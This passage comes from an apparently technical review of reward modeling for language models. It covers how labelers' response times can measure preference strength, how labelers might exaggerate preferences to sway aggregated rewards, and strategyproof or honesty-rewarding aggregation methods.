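In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the diffusion model to speed up learning about one person. Their system asks a series of questions within a time limit and then recommends an option. Their motivating example is an online shop whose customers skip almost every product, so the choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

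To estimate d/h, the system divides the gap between the two shares of choices by the average decision time for each pair of options, then fits a linear regression to the results. Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to participants' choices and times in three datasets, then simulated the system on each dataset. The system found the best option more reliably than one that used choices alone, and ignoring non-decision time made little difference. A formula that combines choices and times to recover d itself performed well less consistently.

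For one person, estimating d/h instead of d loses nothing, but across labelers it weights each person's preferences by 1/h. A labeler who hurries because the work pays per task would therefore gain influence.

Language datasets rarely contain repeated answers to the same pair, so there is usually no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train one model to predict the average time for each pair and another to estimate the reward. With the threshold set to 1, the obvious loss is (Y − rt)², where Y is 1 or −1 depending on the choice, r is the reward difference and t is the predicted time. If the predicted time is 10% too long, the fitted reward difference is 9% too small.

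To fix this, they start from a rough estimate r₀, which can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and minimize

(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²,

where T is the time that the labeler actually took. The extra term corrects for the mistake in t, so the remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀. Suppose the predicted time is 10% too long and r₀ is 20% too high. The fitted reward is then only about 2% too high. Statisticians call such a loss orthogonal.

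Response times help most when preferences are strong and choices are nearly always the same. By the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues, measuring a gap of 6 logits with a given precision takes about a thirtieth as many labels with response times as without them. Their loss also did better in tests on text-to-image preferences, but both the choices and the response times in those tests were simulated with the diffusion model of decision-making.

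The method assumes that all labelers share one reward function. If the threshold is unknown, the method learns the reward divided by the threshold, which Sawarni and colleagues rightly consider good enough for training on a single shared reward. In a divided population, the fitted reward favors the option the majority prefers. In the 70/30 population, the average choice slightly favors A, and dividing it by the average response time can't change its sign. The fitted difference is 0.13 in favor of A, although the average reward favors B.

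### Ranking each labeler's own comparisons

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the diffusion model and use only the order of the times. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons by labeler, so that a slow reader's times never meet a fast reader's.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the fastest to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial item, the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking, with a score fixed at zero.
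4. Fit one shared reward so that these rankings become as probable as possible. Each comparison's score is the reward of the response the labeler picked minus the reward of the one they rejected.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It builds a ranking from the top, and at each stage it picks the next item with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If a labeler answered two comparisons, and their scores are s₁ for the faster one and s₂ for the slower one, the probability of the observed ranking is

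e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1s in the formula come from the anchor. Scores of 2 and 1 give this ranking a probability of 49%, and scores of 1 and 2 give it 22%, so the fit favors a larger reward gap for the comparison that the labeler answered faster. Because every comparison ranks above the anchor, the fit also favors a higher reward for the response that the labeler picked. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to σ(s₁), the Bradley-Terry probability.

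Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with simulated response times. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five groups, and a random factor stretched or shrank all the times in a group. The method matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data. When the diffusion model generated the times, the method predicted 77.7% of choices correctly and Bradley-Terry 76.3%. Ranking all the groups' comparisons together lowered the method's accuracy to 69.9%, below that of Bradley-Terry, which ignores the times. This is direct evidence, though from a simulation, that speed is a poor common unit of preference strength when people work at different paces.

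Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times on language data, using MultiPref, whose labelers had rated 10,461 responses. The times did not help. The researchers suspect this was because the labeling form also required labelers to record how strong their preference was and justify it, which lengthened the times for reasons unrelated to preference.

Their positive result on language data came from ranking comparisons by how much the four labelers of each pair agreed. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using the labelers' own reports of a slight or clear preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement is a doubtful measure of how much people care. A pair on which all four labelers mildly preferred tidier formatting would rank above a pair on which one labeler found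 a response deeply insulting and the other three didn't mind.

Ranking response times within each labeler shows which questions matter most to that person, but not who cares more overall. In the earlier example, a patient and two readers want opposite responses, but the patient cares mostly about a medical prompt and the readers mostly about a poem. Both effects appear in this example if everyone picks their preferred response and answers faster on the prompt they care about more.

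| Method | Medical prompt | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three labelers' rewards | +5.2 | −1.8 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry fit | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| ResponseRank | −0.11 | −1.40 |

A positive number means that the patient's preferred response has the higher reward. ResponseRank moves the medical prompt most of the way towards a tie, because the patient ranks it first and the readers rank it last. At λ = 20, the model would still give the patient their preferred answer only 10% of the time. If all the patient's preferences were a hundred times weaker, but their choices and the order of their response times stayed the same, the fitted rewards would not change.

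The shared reward's unit is still a logit, now from the Plackett-Luce model, and it measures randomness in the order of a labeler's answers as well as in their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note that these rewards generally differ from those of a Bradley-Terry fit. The method effectively equates one labeler's fastest comparison with another's, even if one of them happened to receive only trivial pairs.

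### Weighting each answer by its own time

The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* recovers a divided population's average reward by weighting each choice by a function of its decision time, even if every labeler answers only once. The paper proves that only one smooth function makes the weighted choices average to d for every possible d. With a threshold of ½, a labeler with no preference takes 15 seconds on average. A choice made after 3 seconds then gets a weight of 8, one made after 6 seconds gets 3, and one made after 15 seconds gets 0.3.

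In the 70/30 population, the majority takes 14 seconds on average and the minority takes 9, so the minority's choices usually get more weight.

| Method | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Average of the labelers' rewards | −0.20 |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | +0.10 |
| Average choice divided by average time | +0.13 |
| Each choice weighted by its own time | −0.20 |

The estimate is noisy because a few quick answers dominate it. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,700 labels on this pair. A random click after one second gets a weight of 28 and adds about as much random error as 45 ordinary answers. Random clicks cancel out on average, but deliberately fast answers would not. Reading time matters more here than it did for Li and colleagues. If a labeler decides in 6 seconds and the developer fails to subtract 9 seconds of reading, the weight falls from 3 to 0.3. With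 long texts, reading can take minutes.

The researchers tested the estimator on real response times from people choosing between sooner and later payments. It did about as well as a version that was given the threshold, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data was used. They point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

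The method also requires everyone to have the same threshold, which the paper compares to assuming the same noise level for everyone in a Bradley-Terry model. A high threshold makes very fast answers extremely rare, so the method estimates the threshold from how rare they are. If labelers' thresholds differ, the fastest answers come from those with the lowest thresholds, so with enough data the estimate approaches the lowest threshold anyone has.

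Suppose half the labelers prefer A by 0.6 and have a threshold of ½, and the other half prefer B by 2 and have a threshold of 1. The average reward favors B by 0.7. But the careful half answers slowly, so the method counts their preference as roughly 0.3 instead of 2, and A wins by about 0.15. (An appendix to the paper discusses adjustments for unequal thresholds.)

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make the same assumption to build a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few of that person's choices, without retraining. They prove that the simple transformer they study misestimates some people's preferences when given only their choices, however many, and that adding response times removes this bias. But they set everyone's threshold to ½.

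If a developer recorded who gave each answer and had enough answers from each person, they could estimate each labeler's threshold separately. That would restore the careful half's influence in the example, but it would not help the labeler who works in a second language at a quarter of the speed. Her preferences would still look half as strong as those of the person she copies.

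## Exaggerating one's preferences to gain influence

So far every labeler has answered sincerely, but a labeler who knows how a developer combines rewards can sometimes get a better result by answering as if they had different preferences. In the five-response example, variance normalization picks A, which is worth nothing to labeler 2. Labeler 2 likes B best and C almost as much. The table shows what happens if labeler 2 pretends that C is worthless too.

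| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 2's true rewards | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeler 2's false report | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalized total, true rewards | 2.69 | 2.41 | 2.20 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Normalized total, false report | 2.69 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

The false report lowers labeler 2's standard deviation from 4.66 to 4, so each remaining point counts for more, and B overtakes A. At λ = 20, with equal base probabilities, B's share of responses rises from 0.4% to 83%. Labeler 2 can produce the same effect through comparisons alone, by continuing to pick B and choosing at random whenever C appears beside A, D or E. The random choices look like carelessness.

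Labeler 2 can do even better with a different lie, reporting 10 for B, 0 for A and 5 for the other three responses. Their standard deviation is then 3.16, and B wins by 3.43 to 2.69. No report can put two out of n responses more than √(2n) standard deviations apart, and this one reaches that limit. The limit is 3.2 for five responses and 14 for a hundred, so labelers can exaggerate more when the reference set is larger.

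Range normalization leaves less room for exaggeration. It picks B by 1.1 to 1.0 because labeler 1 gives B a tenth of a point. If labeler 1 reports 0 for everything except A, then A and B tie at 1.0, and at λ = 20 A's share rises from 11% to 47%. Labeler 1 can't do better, because a scale from 0 to 1 allows a gap of at most one point, and labeler 2 already scores B a full point above A.

If both labelers exaggerate as much as they can, A and B tie under either rule. The normalized sum is then a vote between the two leading responses and no longer reflects how strong the labelers' preferences are.

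### Exaggeration in each kind of feedback

| Feedback and how the developer combines it | How a labeler exaggerates | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, with a separate reward for each labeler, added in logits | Pick the preferred response every time, even when it is close | None, unless the developer caps the rewards |
| Choices, pooled | The same | One vote per comparison |
| Ratings, averaged | Use only the ends of the scale | The length of the scale |
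| Stated payments, added | Type larger amounts | None |
| A fixed budget of tokens | Move tokens to the prompts where the result is close | The budget |
| Choices weighted by response time | Click sooner | None, since the weight keeps growing as the time shrinks |

A labeler who prefers response A to response B by 1 logit picks A 73% of the time. If they pick it 95% of the time, the fitted reward gap between the two roughly triples. The extra picks of A need not be false, since the labeler does prefer A on balance. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honest labeling as answering with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to one's true reward, so a labeler who thinks hard and always picks the better response is misreporting by their definition. They chose this definition to separate manipulation from correcting one's own noise, but a developer who sees only the labels can't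 tell the two apart.

In a pooled model, where each labeler's influence levels off, people with weak preferences have the most to gain from exaggerating. Someone who prefers A by 0.1 logits picks it 52.5% of the time, which gives A a net twentieth of a vote. By always picking A, they give it a full vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that once everybody always picks the response they prefer, pooled training is strategyproof, provided the training pairs resemble the pairs the model is used on. Pooled training then works like a lottery among labelers, and the only effect of lying is that a labeler gets a response they like less if they are drawn.

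That result concerns a model that chooses between two responses at λ = 1. A strongly tilted model mostly produces its top-ranked response, and lying can change which response that is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this point to Siththaranjan and others, who noted that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%, so B comes first. If half of the majority falsely report A-C-B, B's rate drops to 55% and A comes first.

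A fixed budget prevents anyone from exaggerating every preference at once, but people can still gain influence by moving tokens between prompts. In the earlier example, the patient won the medical prompt by 97 tokens to 57, and the two readers won the poem by 143 to 3, with far more tokens than they needed. If one reader moves 50 tokens from the poem to the medical prompt, the readers win the medical prompt by about 107 to 97 and still win the poem by 93 to 3.

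### How much damage one labeler can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues model k labelers, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Each labeler's weight vector has Euclidean length at most B. Each labeler receives a fixed set of n pairs to compare and may answer as if they had any weights they like. The developer estimates the weights from these answers and chooses a policy. Labelers care about their own true reward under that policy, while the developer wants the highest average true reward across labelers.

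In their first example, two labelers each put a weight of 1 on a different feature, say accuracy for labeler 1 and warmth for labeler 2. Response a scores ½ on both features, while response b scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The labelers' rewards sum to 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a wins. If labeler 1 also claims to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, the reported sum for a falls to ½ and b wins, which gives labeler 1 ¾ instead of ½. In a similar example, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, because labeler 1 seems to be badly off under a.

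The second example shows how much others can lose. Suppose there are eleven labelers and the limit B is 10. Ten of them put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and labeler 1 puts a weight of 1 on humor. Nobody cares about a third feature, such as the number of bullet points.

| | Accuracy | Humor | Bullet points | True total | Total if labeler 1 claims a weight of 10 on bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
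| Response a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 9.999 | 9.999 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 9.9995 |

The lie makes b win, so labeler 1 gains 0.01 and the others lose almost everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the remaining welfare arbitrarily small by moving the numbers closer to their limits.

The lie succeeds in this example because the limit on weights is ten times the strength of anybody's honest preference. If the other ten labelers' preferences were as strong as the limit allows, a would lead by about 100 to 10 and the lie would fail. A tight limit on rewards therefore restrains liars, though it also reduces the influence of people with strong preferences. The example also assumes a policy that always produces the top-scoring response. With rewards this close, a model at λ = 20 would produce a and b about equally often, and half of the welfare would remain.

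### What a strategyproof method gives up

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, then the same voter always decides the outcome. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't address how hard it is to lie successfully. In the opening example, labeler 2 had to know that the contest was between A and B. If B had been unavailable, labeler 2's report would have lost them a response they valued at 9.

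Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that any strategyproof training method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare. They turn an election into a labeling task by giving each response its own feature. Each labeler's favorite response is worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less than 1, and every other response almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the theorem either one labeler decides the outcome or only two responses can ever win.

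Suppose there are four labelers and labeler 1 alone decides the outcome. Labeler 1 values response a at 1 and response b at 0.99, while the other three value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The method must produce a, for a total utility of about 1, although b would give 3.99. If instead the method can only ever choose between two responses, the labelers may all care about two others, and the total utility is then close to zero.

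For methods that randomize, their proof treats every strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two options. In their test case, each of the k labelers has a private favorite worth 1, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. Choosing a random labeler's favorite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives almost k. But Gibbard's theorem for randomized rules also allows rules in which one labeler chooses from a menu of lotteries. For example, a developer could draw a labeler at random and flip a coin between that person's top two responses. Nobody gains by lying about their top two, and this rule reaches more than half of the best welfare in the test case. The bound of 1/k returns if each labeler has many private favorites worth about as much as the shared response, because one person's answers don't reveal which of those responses the others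 like.

The theorem allows labelers to have any preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues find additional strategyproof methods when rewards are weighted sums of features and the model decides each pair separately. Each labeler then votes for one side of each pair, and any rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for a side never hurts that side. Votes again leave out the strength of preferences, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating, but the welfare loss has no limit in the worst case, when a small group cares enormously and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The paper's four datasets contained no such extreme conflict, and a lottery among labelers lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare.

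Methods that return a ranking rather than a single response can also be manipulated. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that people want the final ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs of options as possible. With four or more options, no method that treats people alike and respects unanimous rankings is strategyproof. Under Borda's rule and related rules, there is no limit to how many times better a person can do by lying than by voting honestly.

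### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose three labelers put weights of −1, 1 and 2 on a feature. The average is 0.67 and the median is 1. If the third labeler claims a weight of 200, the average jumps to 67 and the median stays at 1. That labeler could move the median only by reporting less than 1, which would move it further from their true weight of 2. The middle labeler has no reason to misreport, because the median already equals their true weight.

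Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the general principle that a method is strategyproof exactly when each labeler in effect receives their favorite item from a menu determined only by the other labelers' reports. Here the others report −1 and 2, so the middle labeler can choose any median from −1 to 2, and honestly reporting 1 selects their favorite.

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose has three steps:

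1. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward to each labeler separately, with a margin of error around the weights.
2. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

They assume the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if the median is negative. With precise estimates and an odd number of labelers, this is a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, so the size of a labeler's weight makes no difference.

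Features of text rarely vary so freely, and without this assumption labelers can again benefit from exaggerating. Suppose the only two available responses are a and b from earlier, where a scores ½ on accuracy and ½ on warmth, and b scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. Three labelers give accuracy and warmth the weights (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1).

| | First labeler's report | Median weights | Reward of a | Reward of b |
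|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Exaggerated | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 | 2.25 |

The exaggerated report raises the median weight on accuracy from 1 to 3, and the first labeler gets b, which they prefer. The developer is now trading accuracy against warmth, so the sizes of the median weights matter as well as their signs.

Taking medians feature by feature can also override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose three labelers each put a weight of 3 on a different feature and −1 on the other two. A response that scores 1 on all three features is worth 1 to each of them, and one that scores −1 on all three is worth −1. But the median weight on every feature is −1, so the method picks the second response. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds the same tension in a general theory of group judgments. A rule must decide each issue separately to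 be immune to manipulation, but the median rule, which does so, can't guarantee that the group's judgments are consistent with one another.

### How good the guarantees are

Estimation error makes the median method only approximately strategyproof. By lying, a labeler can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and κ is larger when that labeler's pairs give little information about some policies the developer could choose. The remaining incentive to lie is fairly harmless. A labeler with a small positive weight might exaggerate it so that noise doesn't make it look negative, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same welfare guarantee whether labelers are honest or do this.

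With probability close to 1, they say, the average welfare falls short of the best by at most an amount of the order of

√(d/k) + C k √(d/n),

where C measures how well the pairs cover the best policy. The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. Keeping it constant with ten times as many labelers takes a hundred times as many comparisons from each person. This may be too pessimistic. The factor k appears because the proof adds up the errors of all labelers, although a median can't move further than the largest single error.

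The first term, which covers the difference between the median and the average, is more troubling. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that this difference shrinks as the number of labelers grows. In the March 2025 version, they prove that few labelers lie far above the average, but then assume that few lie above it by any distance, however small. If 70% of labelers put a weight of 1 on a feature and 30% put −3 on it, the average is −0.2, but the median settles at 1 as the number of labelers grows. The claim holds for populations in which the median and the average coincide, such as symmetric ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues still state in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract that the method converges to the optimal policy as labelers and samples increase.

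A median therefore ignores the minority's honest −3 as well as a liar's. The developer can't tell from the choices alone whether a labeler is badly hurt or pretending to be, so a method that ignores exaggerated strength of preference also ignores real strength.

### Making honesty pay

Instead of ignoring strength, a developer can reward labelers for reporting it accurately. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study labelers who give feedback in many rounds, for instance weekly. Each labeler states the probability that one response is better than another. The system averages these probabilities, trains and deploys the model, and then learns from customers which response they preferred. After each round it multiplies a labeler's weight by

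1 − α × (average squared error of their stated probabilities),

where α is a small step size.

Under squared error, a labeler who wants more weight does best to report what they believe. A labeler who believes that customers will prefer A with probability 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21 if they say 0.7 and 0.30 if they say 1. Hao and Duan measure the system's regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the best single labeler. Over T rounds the regret grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero, whereas with equal weights it does not. They confirm this in simulations where the labelers' preferences and the customers' verdicts are both random numbers.

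Taking the median does not ensure truthful reports in Hao and Duan's setting. They assume that labelers want the system to adopt the number they report, whatever it is, so the reports all drift towards a common value that may be nobody's real opinion. Labelers who care about what the model does have no reason to do this. Kleine Buening and colleagues object to the assumption on these grounds, and consider it more realistic that people want a better policy.

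Honesty also depends on labelers believing that customers share their taste. Suppose a labeler prefers B 80% of the time but knows that 70% of customers prefer A. The labeler's expected squared error is 0.46 if they report their own probability of 0.2 for A, but only 0.21 if they report the customers' 0.7. The scheme then rewards labelers for predicting customers' preferences instead of reporting their own, and people with unusual tastes get less weight if they stay honest.

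Charging people money can also encourage honest reports. Rawat lists proposals that adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. In the first two-person example, person 1 would gain 2 from response A instead of B and person 2 would lose 1, so A wins. If person 2 claims a loss of 3, B wins, but person 2 then owes 2, the amount person 1 loses, to avoid a loss of only 1. This removes the incentive to exaggerate. However, the mechanism measures every preference in dollars, so it favors the rich, as summing stated payments does.

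### Do real labelers misreport?

Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Hao and Duan observe real labelers trying to steer a model. Hao and Duan only suggest that a user rating a language model's responses might give a 0 or a 10, the ends of the scale, to pull the overall rating towards their own view. They also mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, supposedly to gain influence, though a more common explanation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

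The closest evidence on labelers is about unreliable answers rather than deliberate lies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent labelers may have no firm opinion, or may read the question differently.

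Contract labelers have little reason to lie, since they rarely know how a developer will combine their answers and may never use the model. An advocacy group invited to help shape a public chatbot would care about the result and have a reason to learn how the answers are combined. Comparisons that include a gibberish response would not reveal exaggeration by the group's members, because they could still recognize gibberish.
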